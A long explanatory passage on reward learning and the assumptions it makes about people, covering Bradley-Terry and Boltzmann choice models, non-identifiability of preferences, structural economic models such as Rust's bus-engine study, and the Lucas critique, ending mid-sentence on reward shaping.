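# Structural Assumptions and Data Efficiency in Learning Human Values

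## What reward learning assumes about people

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that estimates what people value from what they do or choose. It produces a reward function, which scores states of the world, actions or pieces of text by how much a person values them. Other software can then use those scores to plan or train. The approach exists because many goals are hard to write down directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to express one as a formula over the robot's sensor readings.

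An observer sees only behaviour and has to infer the reward function behind it. A pattern of behaviour is called a policy, meaning a rule, possibly a random one, that determines which action an agent takes in each state. (Economists also use "policy" for taxes and regulations. A change to the rules or environment in which people act, such as a new toll or a new task, is better called an intervention.) Inferring a reward function from a policy requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One behavioural model is that people always take the best action open to them. Another is that they usually take the better of two options, but make more mistakes when the two are close in value. Every method of inferring rewards includes a behavioural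 model, because behaviour by itself fits many different reward functions.

Skalse and Abate point out that a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The models in everyday use are much simpler and mostly describe a person who optimises, with some noise.

### Three ways to learn from people

The simplest set-up, called imitation learning or behavioural cloning, uses no reward function. A program learns from records of people's behaviour to predict the action they took in each state. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the procedure does not require the actions to be good. Developers of language models use this method early on, when they turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. People write good answers to prompts, and the model learns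 to produce similar ones.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes the same kind of record and infers a reward function under which the actions make sense. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns a policy by trial and error. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to recover how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

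Learning from pairwise comparisons requires less of people. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from their choices while a reinforcement learner trained to score highly on it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The method suits tasks that people can judge but cannot easily perform, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body.

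Language-model training follows the same procedure, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many of these choices to score any answer. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Reward models of this kind remain in wide use, although *IRPM* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly use language models as judges instead.

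*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that demonstrations and comparisons can both be described as a person picking an option from a set. In a comparison, the set is the two clips on the screen, while in a demonstration it is every course of action the person could have shown. Switching a robot off is also such a choice, since the person could have left it running. But nobody observes everything a demonstrator might have done, so the analyst has to guess the set, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward.

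### From reward to choice

Once behaviour is a choice from a set, the behavioural model has only to supply the probability of each option. The usual candidate is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option c with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward r(c):

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the set, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, all options are equally likely. As β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With β = 1 and three options worth 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When actions have later consequences, the formula replaces the immediate reward with the action's total value, which includes expected future rewards.

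With two options and β = 1, the same formula simplifies to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 3 and answer B a reward of 2. The probability that a person prefers A is then 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and no difference gives 0.5. Rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73, so comparisons can only be used to learn differences in reward. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

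The link function turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) writes it as a general function F, which is a logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. The logistic curve corresponds to assuming that each option gets a random bonus on top of its reward, drawn from a lopsided distribution called the Gumbel, and that the person takes the option with the higher total. A different distribution would give a different curve. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the bonus represents something the chooser knows and the observer does not, while some work in machine learning treats it as error. The formula is much the same under both interpretations, but for someone trying to learn a person's values, it matters whether an odd choice was a mistake or had a good reason that nobody recorded.

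The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each option has a single numerical value, that choices between two options depend only on the difference between their values, and that mistakes approach zero as that difference grows. With larger sets of options, Boltzmann rationality also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes means that a third option doesn't change the odds between the other two. Practitioners know that people don't fit these assumptions exactly. Christiano and colleagues did not expect mistakes to disappear, since human raters err at some constant rate even when the better clip is obvious, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With that correction, the probability that a rater picks the clip with the higher reward is 0.71 instead of 0.73 when the reward difference is 1, and it never exceeds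 0.95.

Other errors are systematic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may favour a confident answer that is wrong. The formula can attribute this bias only to the reward, so confidence looks like something people value. People also change over time. Several researchers have modelled human uncertainty or suboptimality explicitly, but the works on this that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews all assume the person's policy is fixed, which excludes anyone who is still learning.

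*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the reliance on a single reward a strong structural restriction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation and does not claim that human values "are literally scalar or logistic". Both views can be right, because an approximation that ranks two similar answers well may still do badly when a language model is trained extensively to maximize its scores.

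### Fitting the reward to the data

Estimation has to infer rewards from observed choices, using formulas that predict choices from rewards. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which selects the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

r̂ = the r that maximises Σ log P(choice i | r), summed over all observed choices i

Taking logarithms turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum, which is easier to handle. Suppose annotators preferred A to B in 73 of 100 independent comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 makes that result about 59,000 times as probable as a difference of 0, and about 4,300 times as probable as a difference of 2. The best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 0.99.

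The reward model behind a chatbot uses a neural network to compute rewards from the text, because there are too many prompts to fit a separate number to each answer. Training adjusts the network's weights by the same criterion. This is logistic regression on reward differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the binary logit, a standard economic model of choice between two alternatives. Economists have fitted closely related models to people's choices since the 1970s.

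### Structural and reduced-form models

Economists distinguish structural models from reduced-form models, and a reward learner has to choose between the two. The parameters of a structural model represent underlying causes, such as preferences and beliefs, and are meant to stay fixed under stated interventions. A reduced-form model relates observed variables without separating out the causes. Rawat and Rust class imitation learning as reduced-form, because it summarises what people do, and inverse reinforcement learning as structural, because it tries to recover why they do it. Fitting a reward to comparisons is also structural if the reward is supposed to represent what people value and not just predict their next choice.

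Jacob Steinhardt (2018), in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, explains the difference with a consumer who buys a drink. Let x be what the analyst knows about the consumer and the drinks on offer, let y be the purchase, and let z be the consumer's utility, which nobody observes. A structural model describes how x bears on the utility and how the utility leads to the purchase. In symbols it is a joint distribution p(y, z | x). Summing over every value the utility might take removes it:

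p(y | x) = Σ p(y, z | x), summed over all z

That leaves the reduced form, which predicts purchases directly from x. This may be all a shop needs to decide how many bottles to stock next week. But suppose half the customers value cola one unit above lemonade and the other half value it one unit below. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group buys cola 73% of the time and the second 27%, so cola makes up half of sales. Cola would also make up half of sales if every customer were indifferent, so the shop would place the same order in both cases even though the customers' preferences are quite different.

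A value learner needs more than the reduced form because its purpose is to infer z, but the data can only check its predictions of y. Steinhardt calls it "a notational sleight of hand" to assume that z is the consumer's utility just because the analyst has given it that name. Suppose people like cold drinks on warm days, but the records leave out the temperature. If warm days happened to coincide with a recorded variable, such as a sales promotion, the promotion will seem to make people like cold drinks. The fitted model may instead become less certain about utilities in general, or estimate them as closer together so that noise can account for people switching between drinks. Steinhardt expects some mixture of these effects in practice, which would systematically bias the analyst's conclusions about consumers.

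### Why more data does not cure a wrong model

The drinks model without a thermometer is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Misspecification is easy to confuse with overfitting, where a model is too flexible for the few observations available and fits their noise. More data fixes overfitting but not misspecification, and Steinhardt shows why using the example of a straight line fitted to points on a quadratic curve.

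If we fit a straight line to many points on the curve y = x², spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the best fit has a slope of 1 and is never off by more than 0.17 in that range. But at x = 3 it predicts 2.8, where the correct value is 9. Points spread evenly between x = 2 and x = 3 give a slope of 5. The two slopes differ because a curve has no single slope, not because the estimates are noisy. Statisticians call the value an estimate like this settles on as data grow the pseudo-true value, and here it depends entirely on where the data came from.

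RogerDearnaley, commenting on Steinhardt's post, objected that a capable learner would not stay with a line but would try other curves and soon settle on the quadratic. This is correct for the line, because plotting the errors reveals the bend, but nobody can plot the errors in an estimate of a hidden utility. A model may predict every purchase well and still be wrong about why people bought, and the mistake may only surface when circumstances change. Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions across many different situations, including interventions, so that it has to be right about any part of the utility that would change what somebody does in one of them.

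Skalse and Abate observe that a developer who wants a good imitation can use a reward function that misstates the demonstrator's aims, as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour. Such a reward function is not enough for a developer who wants to know what the person values. Assumptions also have to fill any gaps in the data, and a false assumption fills them wrongly. How much developers should assume about people therefore depends on the data they have and how they will use the reward.

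## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

A developer must make some assumptions to learn a person's values from behaviour, even at the risk that they are false. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that, without assumptions, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine both what a person wants and how well that person pursues it.

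Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always output π.

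Suppose somebody makes tea every morning and never coffee. She may like tea and choose what she likes, she may detest tea and reliably choose the worst option, or she may have no preferences and make tea by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, but a household robot trying to satisfy her preferences should buy tea in the first case and hide it in the second, while in the third nothing it does matters to her.

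The same three accounts exist for any policy. Let R_π give a reward of 1 to whatever action the person takes in each state and 0 to every other action. Then these pairs all produce π:

- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with R_π
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −R_π
- an indifferent planner, which always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere

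Negating both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged for sophisticated planners too. If −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R), so a person with reward R and planner p behaves exactly like one with reward −R and planner −p.

Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity, in which two reward functions agree in one environment but differ in another. An observer can often resolve it by watching an optimal agent in both. Watching in more environments does not separate the tea lover from the tea hater, because both accounts fit the behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its shortfall from the best policy at least half the largest shortfall possible. An assistant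 that cannot rule out any reward function therefore risks a shortfall at least that large.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The obvious reply is that the tea hater is a silly hypothesis. Scientists reject contrived explanations all the time by preferring simple ones, and a reward learner could do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Their argument has two steps:

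K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

The first holds because running p on R gives the policy for any compatible pair. The second holds because each of the three degenerate pairs is the policy plus a little extra code. Together they imply that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, because the constants depend on the language and somebody could design one in which the true pair is a single symbol.

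Preferring simpler explanations helps even less in telling a person's values from their opposite. Code that searches for the smallest number is as short as code that searches for the largest, and flipping the signs in a table of rewards doesn't make the table longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Slovic and Tversky found this in 1974 with the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. Some participants changed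 their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of a person could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. If brains compute actions from goals, the shortest program for the policy might contain the goals and the planning, and the degenerate pairs would then need a copy of both. Armstrong and Mindermann can reply that a reasonable pair also determines how far each action falls short of the best one, and nobody has found a simple way to calculate that from the policy. Neither side has a proof. But even if the objection is right, simplicity favours the true pair over the degenerate ones only by the length of their extra code, and it gives almost no reason to prefer the true pair to the one with its signs flipped.

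Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. A physicist could describe the universe with empty laws and a complete list of events, but a preference for simpler theories seems to deal with that problem well enough. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post on the same result, answers that it hardly matters in practice which of two physical theories with identical predictions is right. The choice between preferences does matter, because an assistant that maximises R does the opposite of one that maximises −R.

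Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well does not rule out the degenerate pairs, though for two of the three they have to give the planner access to the reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy one in the other half, and nothing suggests that the reasonable pair is simpler than that.

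A robot that asks people what they want still has to make assumptions about them, because speech is also behaviour. A thoroughly anti-rational person, who always acts against their own preferences, would ask for tea even if they hated it. What people say is good evidence about what they want only if the listener assumes that they are mostly sincere and know their own minds.

Even looking inside a person's head might not reveal their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling with a hand that almost certainly wins. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. Reading her decision procedure would show which case is true if one step were accurately labelled "probability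 of winning", but brains have no such labels. In an online discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that a perfect model of the brain wouldn't help without a further function that converts a snapshot of the model into beliefs, preferences and biases.

People do infer each other's preferences every day, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone. The two researchers call these normative assumptions and hope that a few weak ones, combined with data, will be enough.

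### Bus engines and patience

Economists ran into a similar problem while assuming that people are rational. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided which buses should get a new engine. Replacing an engine is expensive, but an old one costs more to run and may break down with passengers aboard. Rust had ten years of monthly records for 104 buses and wanted to infer how costly Zurcher thought an ageing engine was. He called this the inverse of the usual problem, in which an engineer starts with the costs and works out the best replacement rule.

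The running costs inferred from Zurcher's decisions depend on the discount factor, the weight he is assumed to give next month's costs relative to this month's. Rust fitted the model with a discount factor of 0.9999, which makes Zurcher very patient, and again with 0, which makes him care only about the current month. For the newer buses, the first model estimates that monthly running costs rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, so a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs $225 a month more to run than one with a new engine. Converting the second model's estimates to dollars in the same way gives about $126 per 5,000 miles, or roughly $7,500 a month at 300,000 miles. This estimate is higher because someone who ignores future costs would pay about $9,500 for a new engine only if the old one were already very expensive to run.

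The records favoured a patient Zurcher over a short-sighted one only because Rust assumed that costs rise in a straight line with mileage. With that assumption, the decisions were about 600 times as probable under the patient model as under the short-sighted one. When he let costs take any value at each of 90 mileage levels, the two models fitted exactly equally well. This did not trouble Rust much, because he knew from outside the data that running costs do not rise as fast as the short-sighted model requires.

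Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much an analyst has to assume in models of this type. These models add a random shock to each option's utility, like the random bonus behind the Boltzmann formula. Magnac and Thesmar also assume that people know the true odds of what will follow each choice. They show that the data then fix the utilities only after the analyst has specified:

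- the discount factor
- the probability distribution of the shocks
- the payoffs, now and later, of one reference option

For each way of filling in this list, exactly one set of utilities matches the observed choices. If an entry changes, a different set matches those choices equally well.

The calculation runs backwards from choices. The shares of people choosing each option, together with the distribution of the shocks, give the difference in total value between an option and the reference. Subtracting the part that comes from the future leaves the difference in immediate utility:

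u(option) − u(reference) = difference in total value − δ × gain in future value

Here δ is the discount factor. Suppose 73% of people take a training course and the rest stay at home. Under the logistic curve, the total value of the course is about 1 unit higher than that of staying at home. Suppose also that later choices, combined with the assumed payoffs of staying at home, imply that the course adds 2 units to a person's future value. The inferred immediate payoff of the course, relative to staying at home, is then 1 if δ = 0, 0 if δ = 0.5, and -0.8 if δ = 0.9. In the last case, people dislike the course and take it for the sake of their careers. The inference also depends on the payoffs assumed for the reference option, staying at home. If staying at home later on is worth 1 unit more to people who took the course than the analyst had assumed, the inferred dislike at δ = 0.9 grows from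 0.8 to 1.7.

An exclusion restriction helps the analyst learn the discount factor, δ, from data. It assumes that two situations differ in what a choice leads to later but not in its value now. Suppose a second group enjoys the course exactly as much as the first but gains 4 from it in future value instead of 2. If 94% of them enrol, δ must be about 0.9. This result depends on assuming that both groups enjoy the course equally and that the shocks have a known distribution. Two common modelling devices do not help: a final date after which the analyst knows all values, and an option that nobody can leave once they have chosen it.

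Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is far wider than Rust's, since it extends to people who aren't trying to get what they want. But Rust's two versions of Zurcher are both perfect optimisers, so behaviour doesn't reveal values even if we assume rationality.

### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

Some assumptions are unavoidable, but *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) explored how weak they can be in practice by trying to learn the planner from data. In its example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that treats all mistakes as random noise can't tell that the student misjudged the time. One that attributes mistakes to a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing through the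 night.

The experiments used simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these demonstrators planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve types in total. The researchers modelled the planner with a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. They could train the network to imitate a demonstrator, then use it to find the rewards that best explained new behaviour.

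Shah and colleagues had to assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way on every similar map. This does not rule out the sign-flipped explanation, so they needed a second assumption and tried two alternatives. In the first, they assumed that the rewards were known for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, and learned the planner from those. In the second, they assumed that demonstrators are close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

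The table shows each method's score, which is the percentage of the maximum true reward earned by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average over 12 demonstrators | Perfect demonstrator | Noisy demonstrator with no other bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes a perfect planner | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
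| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact algorithm, assumes a perfect planner | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the second method earned almost no reward without the near-optimal start. Yet the version without that start predicted 72.4% of the perfect demonstrator's actions on new maps, compared with 63.6% for the version with it. Anyone choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were nearly worthless, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes.

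The last row replaces the network with an exact planning algorithm. On the perfect demonstrator it scored about ten points higher than the learned planners, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases "is dwarfed by the loss" from using a neural network to plan. That holds for most of the demonstrators without noise, including the biased ones, where the exact algorithm usually scored above 95%. But it doesn't hold for the whole set, because the exact algorithm did very badly with some noisy demonstrators and averaged well below either learned planner. Shah and colleagues also expected better networks than those of 2019 to reduce the loss. Learning biases would still require assuming near-optimality or known rewards. They recommended a middle ground between flexible learning and what researchers already know about human biases, and cautioned that real people probably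 have different biases in different tasks, which would break the assumption that both methods share.

### How much each assumption buys

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares a weak assumption with a strong one. It studies a person who is still learning what they like, such as a viewer trying different film genres, and an observer who sees the viewer's choices but not how much the viewer enjoyed them.

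The weak assumption is that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average shortfall per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the person did last. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the person's. When there are several states, the observer makes a separate guess for each, and their total shortfall exceeds the person's by at most the number of states.

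In general, a person's behaviour reveals at most which action is best for them. Suppose a viewer watches only thrillers. She may love thrillers and get nothing from any other genre, or she may like all genres equally. In either case she makes the same choices and could not do better by choosing another genre, so no method can tell the two cases apart. In the worst case, the observer's error about her full reward function never shrinks.

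The strong assumption is that the person chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to their current estimates, and that those estimates approach the truth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that the observer can then recover the whole reward function from how often the person takes each action:

estimated reward of a = (1/β) × (log frequency of a − average log frequency) + a constant

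Suppose a viewer picks thrillers 67 times in 100, comedies 24 times and documentaries 9 times. With β = 1 and the constant set to zero, the estimated rewards are about 1, 0 and −1. If the learner's own estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error also falls towards zero. When there are many states, the guarantee gives more weight to those the person visits often. It is weaker when some actions are very rare, because a few more or fewer choices then change the logarithm a lot.

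The additional information comes from the viewer's less preferred choices. Under Boltzmann rationality, the 9 documentaries reveal how much less she likes documentaries than comedies. If she watched them because a friend was visiting, the formula would still give precise rewards, but they would not measure her own preferences. The observer must also know β in advance, because the same viewing record gives different rewards when β changes (0.5, 0 and −0.5 with β = 2). The paper acknowledges that perfect Boltzmann rationality is an unrealistic model of human limitations, since it requires the person to know the exact value of every option and still choose badly. But knowing only the best action may be of little use once the environment changes, because the person's favourite may no longer be available and the observer doesn't know their second choice.

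## Why structure helps when circumstances change

Strong assumptions about people are most useful for predicting what they will do in conditions the data do not cover. When a new toll, task or building changes the conditions, someone has to judge which parts of people's past behaviour will stay the same.

### Relations that survive an intervention

In 1944, the economist Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain the problem. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal, and the measured relation may be accurate enough to drive by. But it can fail as soon as any working part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold for each part even when other parts change. Haavelmo called relations like these laws highly autonomous, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch, and thought economic theory should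 look for them. We can't identify them by mathematics alone, because less autonomous relations can fit the data just as well.

Suppose commuters choose between two routes. Each minute of travel lowers their utility by 0.1, and each dollar they spend lowers it by 0.5. Route A takes 20 minutes and has a $2 toll. Route B takes 40 minutes and is free.

U(A) = −0.1 × 20 − 0.5 × 2 = −3

U(B) = −0.1 × 40 = −4

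The difference is 1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula 73% of commuters take route A. If the toll rises to $6, U(A) falls to −5 and the share falls to 27%. A model that only counts how often people took each route at the old toll still predicts 73%, however many commuters it counted. The structural model predicts the new share correctly because raising the toll doesn't change how much people dislike paying and travelling.

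The idea that structural parameters stay fixed only under stated interventions goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1962. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, restates his definition, under which no parameter is structural in general. The cost of 0.1 per minute may stay the same whatever the toll, but commuters who could sleep on the way in self-driving cars would probably mind the minutes less. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, adds that whether a model is structural doesn't depend on its using a particular formula, so writing down a utility function doesn't make it structural. Leamer also points out that an analyst cannot tell from a data set which of its features will survive a modification. Unless somebody has already tried the modification, the analyst needs a theory.

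The simpler relation sometimes holds after a change too. In a discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo suggested that what carries over to a new economic regime may be a parameter rather than the average outcome under given conditions. A reply in the same volume objected that such averages can themselves be invariant. The toll road example is consistent with both views. If the road operator repaints the signs but leaves the toll alone, the 73% carries over, so a utility function is unnecessary.

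### Where the toll forecast comes from, and how it can fail

The forecast of 27% used the two coefficients, and somebody has to learn them. If the toll has always been $2 and the travel times have never changed, the data contain one number, the 73%. It implies only that 20 times the cost of a minute, less twice the cost of a dollar, equals 1. Many pairs of coefficients satisfy that equation:

| Cost per minute | Cost per dollar | Share on A at $2 | Predicted share on A at $6 |
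|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 73% | 0.7% |

Past variation in the toll can determine the coefficients. If the toll was once $3 and 62% of commuters took route A, each dollar must lower utility by 0.5. An assumption from outside the data can also determine them. For example, assuming that commuters value their time at $12 an hour leads to the same coefficients.

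But not all variation helps. Suppose the operator charged $3 only on days when roadworks made route B take 50 minutes. On those days 82% of commuters took route A, and a careless analyst would conclude that higher tolls attract drivers. Recording the travel times would not fix this, because the toll was always a dollar for every ten minutes saved, so every row of the table fits both kinds of day. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) explains that the analyst needs either something that changes the price but has no direct effect on the relation under study, or further restrictions on the model. A toll rise to pay off the operator's old debts would work, as long as commuters don't care about the debts.

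Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that many questions about interventions depend only on certain combinations of a model's parameters, which are often easier to learn than the parameters themselves. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) calls the resulting advice Marschak's Maxim, which is to answer a well-posed question with the fewest assumptions needed. For the new toll, the current share and the utility lost per dollar are enough. The utility difference starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 for each of the four extra dollars, so it ends at −1, which gives a share of 27%. The utility lost per minute matters only if the intervention also changes travel times.

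Even with the right coefficients, the structural forecast can be wrong. Suppose employers refund the $4 increase. Commuters still pay $2, 73% of them still take route A, and the model that only counted past choices is right by luck. If employers refund the whole toll, the share rises to 88%, and that model is still much closer than the structural one. The commuters' preferences haven't changed in either case. The structural forecast is wrong because it uses the posted toll, and it would be right if the analyst entered the amount that drivers really pay. Ransom's *Introduction to Structural Models* lists separating preferences from constraints among the difficulties of building credible structural models. A forecast may also need a model of how people affect one another. If drivers who leave route A slow route B to 50 minutes, the two routes become equally attractive and the share on A is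 50%.

### The Lucas critique

Commuters can see the toll before they choose a route, but many other decisions depend on what people expect to happen later, and an intervention can change those expectations. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) used this point to criticise the large statistical models that economists then used to compare taxes and monetary rules. He accepted that the models forecast well in the short run. But their equations summarised people's decisions, and people's best decisions depend on what they expect of future taxes, prices and incomes. A new rule changes what they should expect, and so changes the equations needed to predict its effects.

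In symbols, the models had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government controls, ε is chance and θ is a list of numbers fitted to past data. Forecasters tried out different values of x while holding θ fixed. Lucas proposed writing θ(λ) instead, where λ describes the rule that generates x, and estimating how θ varies with the rule.

One of his examples is a household that spends a fixed proportion, say 90%, of its estimated long-run income. Because some changes in pay are temporary, it bases this estimate partly on a weighted average of past pay. An equation that predicts spending from past income will then fit very well until the government announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year. The household understands that the money will keep coming and immediately spends $900 more. The equation treats the supplement like any other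 rise in pay, which might not last. With a discount factor of 0.95 and weights on past income that shrink by 40% a year, it predicts only about $390 of extra spending in the first year.

Lucas also worked out how large such an error could be for a tax credit on business investment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of tax changes on the assumption that firms expect every change to be permanent. A temporary credit gives firms an extra reason to buy machines now, before it disappears. In Lucas's simplified model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

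1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)

where r is the yearly cost of capital, d is the rate at which machines wear out, q is the chance that an absent credit appears next year, and p is the chance that an existing credit continues. Lucas took r = 0.14 and d = 0.15. For a permanent credit that nobody foresaw, q = 0 and p = 1, and the formula gives 0.29. For one that lasts a year and returns after five years on average, q = 0.2 and p = 0, and it gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. If the credit is always temporary but returns almost at once, the ratio is about 7. Lucas thought that a more realistic delay in firms' purchases would reduce these ratios somewhat. They come from a model and not from measurements of investment, but they show that expectations alone can multiply an effect several times while the firms' aims and technology stay the same.

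The best-known application is to the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment in past data. Suppose output rises half a percentage point above its normal level for every point of inflation above what people expect. While everybody expects 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation comes with an extra 1% of output. If the government tries to keep output higher permanently by holding inflation at 4%, as the past data suggest it can, people come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears.

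Lucas thought the structural approach could predict people's responses only when they and the forecaster understood the new rule in the same way, so he saw no hope of predicting the effects of improvised or unannounced measures. Leamer was sceptical for a related reason. Most empirical work inspired by Lucas assumed that people's expectations had already settled, which Leamer thought not worth taking seriously. In 1985 he also saw no convincing evidence that gaps in people's information mattered much to the economy. He wanted economists to measure expectations by asking people about them.

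### Taking a reward to a new environment

Imitation learning is open to Lucas's criticism because it produces a decision rule suited to the conditions in which the demonstrator acted. A delivery robot that copies a courier may learn to turn left at a certain corner, and that rule stops working if the city closes the street it leads to. A robot that has instead learned the courier's reward function, which favors fast delivery, can plan another route if it has an accurate map of the changed streets, because the closure doesn't alter that reward function.

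Whether it survives depends on what the learned reward describes. Suppose a person at a fork turns left into a garden 73% of the time and right into a muddy lane 27% of the time. One learner gives a reward of 1 for being in the garden, and another gives a reward of 1 for turning left. Both rewards fit the data equally well. If builders then swap the two paths, the first learner sends a robot right, to the garden, while the second, which has in effect copied the old behaviour, sends it left, into the mud.

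A subtler version of the problem involves a technique called reward shaping, in which a designer adds bonuses to a reward function to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a simulated cyclist that received a bonus for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, and learned to ride in circles. They showed that a designer can avoid such surprises by choosing a function Φ, which gives each state a number called its potential, and adding to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ the bonus

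F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

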